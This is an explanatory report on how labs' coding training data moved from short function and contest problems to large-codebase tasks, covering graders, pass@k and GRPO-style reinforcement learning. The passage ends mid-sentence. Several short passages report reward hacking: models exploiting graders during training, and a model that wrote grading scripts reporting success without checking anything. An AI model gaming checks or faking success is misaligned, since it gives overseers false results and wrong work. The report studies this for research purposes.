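# How AI labs' demand for coding training data moved from short algorithm problems to large-codebase work

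## Coding data, graders and the evidence about what labs want

AI labs, the companies and institutes that develop large language models, use programming tasks to train and test their models. They need many of these tasks, and the kind they look for has changed as the models have improved.

In the small one, the model has to write a function that reverses a list. It reads a sentence or two and produces a few lines of code, and it can do so without opening a file or running anything. A program then calls the function on some inputs and compares the results with the right ones:

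```python
assert reverse([1, 2, 3]) == [3, 2, 1]
assert reverse([]) == []
```

If neither line raises an error, the answer passes.

In a large-codebase task, the model has to fix a bug reported by a user of an established piece of software. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 tasks from such reports, and from requests for new features, in 12 open-source Python projects. The reports average 195 words and may not identify the file at fault, while the projects average 3,010 files and 438,000 lines of code, excluding tests. The human programmer's fix changed only about 33 lines on average, so much of the work is finding those lines and understanding what else depends on them. The model submits a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add. The grading program applies the patch and runs the project's own tests. Tests that failed before the human fix and passed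 after it must pass with the model's patch (fail-to-pass tests). Tests that passed both before and after the human fix must still pass (pass-to-pass tests).

A repository is a project's code together with its recorded history of changes. An issue is a written bug report or feature request, and a pull request is a code change submitted for review. Each SWE-bench task comes from an issue and the pull request that resolved it, and the human-written change serves as the reference solution.

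In this report, a task is a prompt that sets a goal, together with a way to grade the result. The grader scores the attempt. In both examples it is a set of tests, but it can also be another model or a person. The environment is the set of files, tools and software in which the model works. Reversing a list needs almost no environment, but fixing a repository bug needs the right version of the project and all the other software it relies on. Engineers often pack these into a container, a sealed installation that they can copy from machine to machine. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, runs its commands and returns the results. An attempt is one complete run at a task, and a trajectory is the recorded steps of that run. People in the industry use these words more loosely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed some of them for the research group Epoch AI, say that the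 terms are not fully standardised and that the line between environment and task is somewhat fuzzy.

The usual account is that demand has moved since 2021 from tasks like the first example to tasks like the second. In the talk *Coding Evals*, Jain (2025), an engineer at the coding-tool company Cursor, describes this change through personal experience, from a first project on generating single lines of data-handling code to one about four years later on generating an entire codebase. "Moved" could mean either that labs stopped wanting algorithm problems or that they added large-codebase tasks while still using the older kind.

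### Three uses of code in training

Part of the difficulty in answering is that labs train on code in three ways, and only one of them strictly needs a grader.

The oldest use treats code as more text for pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of writing. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026), a report from the Chinese lab Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes training the model of that name. The team refreshed its collection from the main code-hosting sites, which added 28% more distinct code tokens. Later in the same kind of training, it added about 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests, some 160 billion tokens. Repositories can therefore matter a great deal to a lab even if it has built no environments from them.

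Training code need not be written by humans, or even be correct. In *K2-Horizon*, a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the K2 Team (2026) describes having a model write 259 million programming tasks, many in the style of contest problems, and then training on model-written solutions that nobody had run. The team argues that a solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, and that discarding it would reduce the variety of the data.

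In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers or whole trajectories, so the lab needs examples good enough to imitate. Jimenez and colleagues gathered another 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests for this purpose from 37 other repositories. They got a much larger set by dropping the requirement that the pull request include tests. With trajectories, the lab can also choose which steps the model learns to imitate. The GLM-5 Team kept the model's mistakes in the trajectories but excluded them from the training signal, so that the model could learn to recover from errors without learning to make them.

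The grader becomes indispensable in reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts. *GLM-5* describes a version for long tasks in which the model attempts the same task $K$ times, the grader gives attempt $i$ a score $r_i$, and training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt in proportion to $r_i - \bar{r}$, where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average score. Suppose two of eight attempts pass, with a pass worth 1 and a failure worth 0. The average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

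Labs' demand for coding tasks depends a good deal on pass rate, the share of attempts that the grader accepts. A task is worth most to a lab when its pass rate is between the extremes, and each improvement in the model pushes some tasks out of that range. One person told Barber and Denain that a lab might discard a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. Algorithm problems that a model always solves would lose their value for reinforcement learning even if nobody had thought of using repositories, but harder algorithm problems would keep theirs.

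It is less clear how much of the demand each use accounts for. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), called reinforcement learning on automatically checkable results the major new training stage of 2025. An employee of one supplier told Barber and Denain that requests for reinforcement learning outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. A founder of another supplier thought that labs behind the frontier lean more towards supervised fine-tuning, because adding examples to a fine-tuning set is much easier than building a large reinforcement learning system.

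### What tests can and cannot check

Code suits this kind of training because a computer can usually check whether a program returns the right value, and can repeat the check over thousands of attempts, whereas grading an essay takes a reader with judgement. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes the usual method as running the model's program in a sandbox against unit tests (small automatic checks of one piece of behaviour), which gives a pass or fail. Researchers have also tried scoring code with a second model instead of running it. According to the same paper, earlier attempts struggled to match real execution, often because training became unstable or because the model found ways to score well without doing the work (reward hacking).

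Tests are also fallible because they can accept incorrect code. In the list example, a function that ignores the original order and sorts the list from largest to smallest passes both checks. Jain gives a real case in which a problem asked for the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates, and the tests accepted a solution that never sorted anything. For short functions, the remedy is to test more inputs. Jain's benchmark, LiveCodeBench, uses about thirty to fifty per problem.

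In a repository, more test inputs help only so far, because the quality of a change depends on more than its output. The best measurement of the gap between passing tests and being good enough to merge is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing who or what had written them. Maintainers decide what goes into a project, and these four would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem.

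That "roughly half" already allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had merged. The finding is about the grader, and only a different grader would change it. It should not be read as a ceiling on what models can do, because the models had one try and no feedback, and the newest dates from 2025.

Tests can also fail correct work, typically because they require a detail that the prompt never mentioned. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, are broken. The causes included tests that were too strict, tests that checked too little, and prompts that were vague or misleading. When the K2 Team had a model build environments and write the graders for them, the model in early runs often wrote a script that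 reported success without checking anything.

A bad grader makes a test score inaccurate, but it does more damage in reinforcement learning, where training strengthens whatever behavior earned the score, including tricks that exploit the grader's flaws. This is presumably why the people Barber and Denain interviewed put resistance to reward hacking above every other mark of quality.

### Why a benchmark looks like a training task

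A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring and comparing models. It has the same parts as a reinforcement learning task: a prompt, usually an environment, and a grader. The difference is whether the lab publishes the score or uses it to update the model. Suppliers build tasks for both purposes. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes a company whose environments are used to train and test agents.

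Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, thinks labs inevitably build training environments that closely resemble benchmarks, which they can do because benchmarks are almost by definition tasks with checkable results. Labs can train on similar problems without contamination, which is the presence of the test problems or their solutions in the training data. Surge AI's supplier catalogue, *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf*, seems consistent with this view, since it advertises repository tasks as compatible with SWE-bench and cites gains on public benchmarks as a reason to buy.

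If that is right, the benchmarks labs compete on are a clue to what they want to train. OpenAI reports benchmark results with every model release, and it acknowledges that flawed benchmarks can distort research priorities. But the clue is a weak one, because scores alone can't explain why models improved. On the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That could be because labs were buying or building thousands of similar tasks, or because models had become better programmers in general.

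### Where the evidence about demand comes from

Labs rarely publish what they buy, so their technical reports are the closest thing to first-hand evidence on whether repository tasks replaced algorithm problems. The GLM-5 Team used both to train the same model. One stage of reinforcement learning included contest problems, many from the competition site Codeforces, and the next used more than 10,000 repository environments. At that lab, then, repository tasks had not replaced algorithm problems by early 2026. But technical reports are selective. The GLM-5 report mentions outside vendors who helped to write mathematics and science questions, but doesn't name them. The K2 Team says that open releases disclose their methods for producing data less often than anything else. Both teams also release their models openly, and OpenAI and Anthropic may not train on the same mixture.

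Press reports cover data purchases, including those of secretive labs. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes demand shifting from labelled data to tasks, environments and graders, with labs now calculating the return on each purchase and blacklisting suppliers whose data turns out to be messy. That fits the usual account, though little of this reporting isolates code. Palazzolo's *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* gives copies of Salesforce and Excel as examples of what labs pay for. Spending on code is even harder to isolate. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, and adds that no separate figure exists for reinforcement learning environments,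 let alone for coding ones. Many of these stories accompany a supplier's fundraising, when the supplier would like demand to look strong.

Interviews have the same problem in a milder form. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups, newer labs and frontier labs, and produced the most detailed public account of how the trade in environments works, including prices and contracts. Startup founders benefit if demand seems high. Researchers at the labs have less reason to exaggerate it, so a claim is more credible when both groups make it. Even a candid founder may not know how customers use the environments. One said it would be hard to tell how much customers use them for reinforcement learning and how much for producing example trajectories.

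Suppliers' catalogues show what is for sale. Turing still lists competitive programming tasks next to terminal and browser environments. This is only mild evidence that someone still buys the programming tasks, because a listing takes almost no effort to keep up and doesn't show whether anything sold. Catalogues also leave out work that suppliers do under exclusive contracts, which may well be the work leading labs care about most.

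Benchmarks give the best record of when attention shifted, because they are public and dated. Jain reports that labs kept adopting new editions of LiveCodeBench, a contest-style benchmark, as they came out. But a lab may keep reporting a score out of habit, or because its rivals do, long after it has stopped buying tasks of that type. Outsiders may also never see the tests that guide its purchases. OpenAI tracks its models on internal benchmarks as well as external ones, and the GLM-5 Team judged its model's engineering work partly on a private suite of frontend, backend and long-running tasks.

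## Short functions and contest problems, 2021 to 2023

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI, Google and Berkeley each published a set of short programming problems within a few months of each other. OpenAI's set, HumanEval, became the one on which nearly everyone reported scores. OpenAI introduced it alongside Codex, a language model it had trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python from the code-sharing site GitHub. Models in 2026 score far higher than the models of these years did.

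Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote HumanEval's 164 problems by hand. They needed new problems because Codex's training data covered much of GitHub, which already held solutions to problems from many other sources. More than ten public repositories had answers to problems from the contest site Codeforces.

### One problem from prompt to score

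A HumanEval prompt is the opening of a Python function. It gives the function's name and inputs, then a docstring, which is a comment saying what the function should do, often with an example or two. The model's job is to continue the text. The first problem, which anyone can read in the copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, asks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. Simplified, it looks like this:

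```python
def has_close_elements(numbers, threshold):
    """Return True if any two numbers differ by less than threshold.
    >>> has_close_elements([1.0, 2.8, 3.0], 0.3)
    True
    """
```

Suppose the model adds these lines:

```python
    for a, b in zip(numbers, numbers[1:]):
        if abs(a - b) < threshold:
            return True
    return False
```

The evaluation software cuts the model off as soon as it begins something new, such as a second function, and joins its lines to the prompt. It then runs the finished function in a sandbox, where bad code can do no damage, against tests that were not in the prompt. One of them might be:

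```python
assert has_close_elements([1.0, 5.0, 1.1], 0.3) == True
```

The function compares each number only with the next one. That works for the example in the docstring, but in this test the close pair is 1.0 and 1.1, which are not neighbours. The function returns `False`, the test raises an error, and the attempt fails. An attempt has to pass every test for its problem, and HumanEval has 7.7 tests per problem on average.

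Earlier researchers had mostly graded code by how closely its text resembled a reference solution. Chen and colleagues argued against this because two correct programs can look nothing alike. In their data, wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

A model picks its tokens partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Codex succeeded in 90% of attempts at adding one to every number in a list, but in only 0.5% of attempts at unscrambling text whose characters had been rotated in groups of three. The standard measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. To estimate it for a problem, the evaluator makes $n$ attempts, counts the $c$ that pass, and computes

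$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ are all failures. If 2 of 10 attempts pass, there are 252 ways to draw five, and 56 of those contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. Chen and colleagues show that computing pass@5 directly from the observed success rate of 20%, as $1 - 0.8^5$, is biased; here it gives 0.67.

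With one attempt per problem, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems and GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved about 70%. The model could often write a correct program, but not reliably, and a lab with good tests could identify the correct attempts. Labs later relied on this gap between occasional and reliable success when they trained models with reinforcement learning.

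### Problems for training

HumanEval was only for testing, so to train Codex further, Chen and colleagues made about 50,000 more problems in the same format, mostly automatically. About 10,000 came from contest and interview-practice websites and 40,000 from open-source projects. For the latter, the team ran each project's own tests while recording the inputs and outputs of every function, then turned those records into unit tests. They had Codex attempt each problem 100 times and discarded any it never solved, reasoning that these were either ambiguous or too hard. Fine-tuning on the reference solutions to the remaining problems raised the model's pass@1 from 28.8% to 37.7%.

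OpenAI was therefore already mining repositories for training tasks in 2021, but it broke them up into single functions. Even realistic large-codebase tasks would have been of little use at this point, because the model struggled with tasks that had many steps. When Chen and colleagues chained simple steps together in one docstring, such as "convert the string to lowercase", each extra step cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three. At that rate, the model would complete a task with a dozen dependent steps less than once in a thousand attempts.

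For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), Google had crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge write 974 problems, known as MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). For each problem, a worker wrote a description (usually one sentence), a function that solved it and three tests. Unlike HumanEval's prompts, MBPP's included all the tests used to check the model's code. Half of the reference solutions were five lines or shorter.

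Google's largest model solved 59.6% of the MBPP test problems, but a problem counted as solved if any of 80 attempts passed, so this score isn't comparable with Codex's 28.8%. The score also depended a lot on how well the crowdworkers had written the problems. One problem asked for the number of squares in a rectangle without explaining what that meant. When the researchers cleaned up 100 problems by hand, performance on them rose from 63% to 79%.

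### Contest problems and AlphaCode

Programming contests were a ready-made source of much harder problems. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced APPS, a set of 10,000 problems collected from sites such as Codeforces and Kattis, half for training and half for testing. They range from tasks about as simple as counting the vowels in a string to problems from olympiad-level competitions. The average problem is 293 words long. Some problems require a single function, as in HumanEval, while others require a whole program that reads input and prints an answer. The test problems have an average of 21 tests each.

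The best model at the time, GPT-Neo, fully solved 1.1% of the test problems and none of those at competition level. Austin and colleagues guessed that contest problems were so hard for models partly because their style hides the algorithm needed to solve them, so they designed MBPP's problems to be literal.

DeepMind built AlphaCode to solve contest problems. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) introduced CodeContests, a dataset with 13,328 training problems, 117 for validation and 165 for testing. The researchers scraped Codeforces and added existing collections to the training set. Contest sites are useful to labs because they supply problem statements, example tests, hidden tests, difficulty ratings, and hundreds of human solutions per problem, including wrong ones. The researchers also split the data by date, so that everything AlphaCode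 trained on had appeared online before any problem used to evaluate it.

AlphaCode then relied on writing an enormous number of programs and choosing well among them:

1. The model wrote up to a million programs per problem, half in Python and half in C++. The prompts included randomly chosen topic tags and difficulty ratings to make the programs more varied.
2. The system ran every program on the example tests printed in the problem statement and discarded those that failed. This removed about 99% of them, which could still leave thousands.
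3. A second model invented more test inputs. Nobody knew the right outputs for these, but the system didn't need them. It ran the surviving programs on the new inputs and put programs that gave the same outputs into the same cluster.
4. It submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten.

Starting with the largest cluster worked best, perhaps because there are many ways to be wrong, while correct programs all behave alike.

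AlphaCode solved 29.6% of the CodeContests test problems when it generated 100,000 programs per problem. Li and colleagues also ran it on ten real Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. They submitted its programs to the site and simulated the time penalties. On average it finished in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle of the field but better than any earlier program had done. Its estimated rating was higher than that of 72% of the users who had competed in the previous six months. This ranking is better than its average contest finish mainly because stronger programmers seem to enter more contests.

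The method took a lot of computation, though. The share of problems solved rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each equal improvement required multiplying the number of programs by the same factor. A better model could reach the same score with far fewer programs.

### What OpenAI asked contractors to write

Contest sites and GitHub are full of finished code but contain much less about how programmers arrived at it. OpenAI seems to have been paying people to supply that missing information. According to Semafor's *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete* (2023), the company hired roughly 1,000 remote contractors in regions such as Latin America and Eastern Europe in the second half of 2022 and the start of 2023. About 40% of them were programmers creating data to teach its models software engineering tasks.

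A developer in South America described to Semafor the five-hour unpaid test for this work. For each coding problem, the developer had to explain in written English how they would approach it, then write a solution. If they found a bug, they had to say what was wrong and how to correct it, instead of just fixing it. The developer guessed that OpenAI wanted a step-by-step record of human thinking to feed to the model.

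That guess is plausible, and this kind of data suits supervised fine-tuning, which needs no tests. But the evidence is thin, because the developer had taken the entrance test and was still waiting to hear back, so the account doesn't cover the paid work. OpenAI declined to comment. Semafor added that contractors of this sort typically lack computer science degrees and write fairly basic code. If so, OpenAI was probably buying problems closer to MBPP than to Codeforces, with explanations that were scarcer than the problems.

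### Why the problems lost value

HumanEval scores climbed quickly. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists a later OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, at 47.0%, and by 2023 GPT-4 had reached 88.4%. That left 19 problems unsolved, too few to tell good models apart or to provide much training signal for reinforcement learning.

Contest problems stayed hard for models longer than short functions did. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists a GPT-4-based method from 2023 that solved 71.1% of the introductory problems in APPS but only 23.3% of the competition-level ones. Jain remembers two benchmarks from the early days, one with scores of 80% or 90% and the other with scores of 1%, neither of which was much use for measuring progress.

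Some of the high scores were also wrong. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that writes extra tests automatically. ChatGPT reads a problem's reference solution and proposes about 30 tricky inputs. The tool then makes small changes to these, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it has around a thousand more. A program passes if its output matches the reference solution's on every input. EvalPlus raised HumanEval from fewer than 10 tests per problem to 764, and the new version was named HumanEval+.

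GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of the solutions that the old tests had accepted was wrong. Two open models overtook ChatGPT in the rankings. Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of the human-written reference solutions. One, meant to check whether a date was valid, rejected 31 December because it lacked a pair of brackets.

On contest problems, a larger share of the programs that passed the tests were wrong. Li and colleagues took 50 problems from each dataset that a small version of AlphaCode had apparently solved, and checked one accepted program for each by hand. The accepted program was wrong for 60% of the APPS problems and 30% of the HumanEval problems. The HumanEval figure is probably higher than Liu and colleagues' one in seven because the small model had 200 tries at each problem, which gave it more chances to pass by luck. For CodeContests, Li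 and colleagues generated extra tests and dropped evaluation problems that still had too few, which cut the share of accepted programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%. Even then, 46% of accepted programs were either wrong or too slow for the contest's rules.

Hendrycks and colleagues had looked into this problem in APPS and concluded that it was negligible, at under 1%. Their figure differs from Li and colleagues' mostly because they used a different denominator. GPT-Neo had apparently solved 12 of the APPS problems with only two tests, but 8 of those solutions were wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues divided the 8 by 886, which is all 890 problems in that group minus the 4 the model had really solved. The model had failed nearly all of those 886. Dividing by the 12 instead gives 67%, similar to Li and colleagues' result. The 67% figure is the one that matters for training, because a lab that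 trains on accepted programs would be rewarding wrong answers most of the time.

### Release dates and contamination

Even a well-tested problem stops working as a test once it appears in the training data. Writing the problems by hand protected HumanEval from this only until OpenAI published them. A model's developers may not know whether the billions of web pages in its training data include a problem or a reworded copy of it.

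In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) got around this by using dates. They collected 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, nearly all on LeetCode and AtCoder, and recorded when each came out. A model whose training data ends in August can't have been trained on a problem released that October. Evaluators can score the model separately on problems from before and after its cutoff, and a sharp drop in its score at the cutoff suggests that it was trained on the older ones.

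The Chinese lab DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model showed the clearest drop. It solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September, when DeepSeek released its models. Harder problems in September seem an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4 Turbo, whose training data ended in April 2023, before any of these problems existed, showed no similar drop. DeepSeek's scores on AtCoder problems also held fairly steady, which suggests that its training data included LeetCode problems. The evidence is weaker for Codestral, a model from the French company Mistral. Its score fell from 36.5% to 28.3%, and ordinary variation between contests might explain some of that.

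Jain and colleagues also found a problem that checking release dates can't fix: many fine-tuned open models did well on HumanEval+ but badly on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. One small DeepSeek model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy LiveCodeBench problems. Closed models and models without this fine-tuning scored about the same on both. The fine-tuning data was probably too similar to HumanEval, so the models got better at that style of problem without getting much better at programming. To improve general programming skill, a lab would have needed more varied data, which Jain and colleagues suspect the closed labs already had.

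Weak tests spoil a problem for both evaluation and training, while contamination mostly spoils it for evaluation. A LeetCode problem that is too old to measure a model can still help train one. LiveCodeBench needed a steady supply of new problems, which the contest sites kept providing for free.

Researchers still use the early sets in 2026. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of prompt wording, measures its results on HumanEval+, and *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) tests on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the version of MBPP with more tests. OpenAI's official copy of HumanEval showed about 300,000 downloads in September 2026. The problems are short, familiar and take little compute to run, which is enough for comparing two ways of using the same model, but they are of little use for judging which frontier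 model is the better programmer. Contest problems have kept a larger role because labs found they could use them for reinforcement learning.

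## Contest problems in reinforcement learning, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Barber and Denain date the start of the wave of reinforcement learning to this model. OpenAI trained o1 on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Hard contest problems suited this training because they take reasoning to solve and a computer can judge the finished program by running tests.

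With tests, people also no longer had to write out the reasoning. The contractors OpenAI hired in 2022 and 2023 seem to have explained their approach to each problem so that a model could imitate it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own reasoning, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to programs that pass the tests.

### From o1 to o3

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported how o1 did in simulated Codeforces contests. Codeforces ratings work much like chess ratings. GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training, had an estimated rating of 808, better than 11% of human competitors. The rating for o1 was 1,673, better than 89%. OpenAI described the training problems only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell how many came from contests.

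OpenAI then trained o1 further on programming and entered the result, o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The model had ten hours for six problems and could submit 50 programs for each, the same as the human contestants. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the extra training concentrated on difficult problems and on writing C++, and during the contest the system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. It chose its submissions much as AlphaCode had done, by comparing the programs' outputs on invented inputs.

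This earned 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Submitting 50 programs at random would have earned 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the system would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal. Like AlphaCode, the system was weakest at choosing which programs to submit.

OpenAI trained its next model, o3, with more reinforcement learning and tested it without an elaborate selection procedure. Its Codeforces rating was 2,724, compared with 2,214 for o1-ioi with the full procedure. In a test after the contest, o3 scored 395.64 on the same IOI problems with 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI still selected those 50 from about 1,000 programs, taking the ones on which the model had spent the most computation.

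During training, o3 also learned to check its own work. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second, simpler but slower program that tried every possibility, then compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs. Engineers had built a similar check into o1-ioi by hand.

OpenAI argued that these reasoning skills extend to ordinary software work. It tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked for faults. The first version of o1 beat GPT-4o by 8.1 percentage points, the finished o1 added 8.6, and o3 added another 22.8. These gains are weak evidence that contest problems in particular helped, because o3 had far more training compute than o1 and OpenAI didn't say what share of that training used contest problems.

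### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, in January 2025 and was much more open about the data. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the coding part of the model's reinforcement learning data had 17,000 contest-style questions and 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from GitHub issues. (A table in the same paper gives 17,000 as the total for both.) Each bug-fixing task came with the issue, the faulty code and unit tests, at least some of which the code failed. So DeepSeek was already using tasks from repositories, but it used more contest problems.

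Contest sites keep many of their tests private, so DeepSeek made its own for 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. It had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs, including very large inputs to catch solutions that are correct but too slow. It then ran people's old submissions against the tests. It discarded any test that a known correct submission failed, and from the rest it selected tests that caught submissions known to be wrong.

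DeepSeek chose not to have a second model grade the reasoning or the code, because it had seen models learn to exploit such graders during long training runs.

R1-Zero, an experimental version of DeepSeek's R1, learned by reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating example solutions, and reached a Codeforces rating of 1,444. The released R1, which combined reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, reached 2,029, better than 96% of human competitors. On software engineering benchmarks, however, R1 was not much better than the model DeepSeek had started from. DeepSeek attributed this to slow grading, which holds up reinforcement learning and had kept the lab from using it on software engineering tasks at a large scale. In early 2025, contest problems were useful for training because they were both hard and quick to grade.

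### Learning from a group of attempts

DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method its researchers had introduced in 2024. For a contest problem, one round goes like this:

1. The current model makes $G$ separate attempts at the problem. DeepSeek used 16.
2. The grader runs each program against the tests and gives attempt $i$ a score $r_i$, which is 1 if the program passes them all and 0 if it doesn't.
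3. The training software compares each score with the group's average $\bar{r}$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $s$, a measure of how much the scores vary:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

4. It adjusts the model so that the tokens in attempts with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and those in attempts with a negative $A_i$ become less likely. A cap discourages large changes in a single update, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

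The updated model then makes new attempts, usually at other problems, and the process repeats.

The GLM-5 Team's version subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation. Dividing gives rare results more weight. With division, if 4 of 16 attempts pass, each passing attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If only one passes, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26 each. That helps on a hard problem, where the one correct program is the most informative attempt in the group. It also makes weak tests more dangerous, because the one program that passed may be wrong.

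An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, uses a second model to predict how well an attempt will score. This model is usually about as large as the one in training, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. GRPO replaces the second model's prediction with the group's average score. As with the GLM-5 Team's version, if all 16 programs pass or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from them and the computation is wasted.

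### How better models use up their tasks

How often this happens depends on the pass rate. If each attempt passes with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts pass with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a mixed group, with at least one pass and one failure, is therefore

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
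| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 6% | 12% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 70% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 99% | 8% | 15% | 47% | 72% |

As a model improves, a task moves down this table from too hard to useful to too easy. This is the main way better models make old tasks useless for reinforcement learning, and it happens even to tasks with perfect tests.

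The need for problems that a model solves only some of the time probably also explains why contest problems returned when they did. APPS had thousands of them with tests in 2021, but the best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tried solved none of the competition-level ones, so nearly every group of attempts would have contained only failures. By 2024, models could solve some of these problems some of the time. Short functions had become too easy by then, as GPT-4 was already solving most of HumanEval in 2023.

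Tasks can also stop being useful within a single training run. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes training a model on competition mathematics with 16 attempts at each question. As training progressed, the model got more questions right on every attempt, which left fewer useful questions in each batch. The researchers then sampled extra questions and discarded any that the model got all right or all wrong. This raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. The same arithmetic applies to any task graded pass or fail, including coding.

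Discarding groups has a price, since the model has already made the attempts. Another approach is to keep trying one task until it has produced both a pass and a failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number of attempts this takes as

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

That comes to 3 attempts at a pass rate of 50%, 50 attempts at 2%, 100 at 99% and about 1,000 at 0.1%.

People who make and buy tasks use similar limits. Several told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If a model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, and the lab can't rule that out unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. One interviewee would still include some tasks with a pass rate of zero, because the model may start to solve them later in training.

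The table doesn't explain the upper limit of roughly 70%, at which one interviewee said a lab might discard a task, because nearly every group is still mixed at that point. A more likely reason is that the model has little left to gain from the task and would learn more from the same computation on a harder one.

*MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's June 2026 report on the reasoning model of that name, describes how the lab selects problems by pass rate. The model first attempts each problem 16 times. If 5% to 80% of those attempts pass, it goes on to a full group of 128, and the lab trains on the group only if 10% to 80% pass. The 10% minimum is well above the interviewees' 2% or 3%, although 128 attempts at a task with a 2% pass rate would almost always include both passes and failures. Microsoft's reason for the limits is that a group with almost identical scores teaches the model little.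 The usable range therefore depends on how much computation a lab will use on weak signals, and a task that one lab rejects might suit another.

Partial credit can also widen the range of useful tasks, at least for hard tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), who work at the supplier Surge AI, use groups of 8 attempts. They calculate that with a pass-or-fail score, 66% of groups would provide no training signal at a pass rate of 5%, and 43% at a pass rate of 10%. So they score each attempt by the fraction of the requested checks it satisfies. An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 gets 0.25 and ranks above one that satisfies none, even if no attempt in the group solves the whole task. IOI problems also allow partial credit because their parts carry separate points. Partial credit doesn't help with a task that the model always solves,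 because every attempt gets full marks.

### Choosing contest problems by difficulty

If a problem's usefulness depends on its pass rate, removing the easy problems from a contest set should make the set more useful for training. Li, Lv and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Cambridge tested this in *Scaling Data Difficulty* (2026). They built MicroCoder, a set of 13,300 real contest problems, mostly from the sites AIZU, AtCoder, CodeChef and Kattis.

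Measuring pass rates directly means having a model attempt every problem several times, which is expensive, so they estimated difficulty first:

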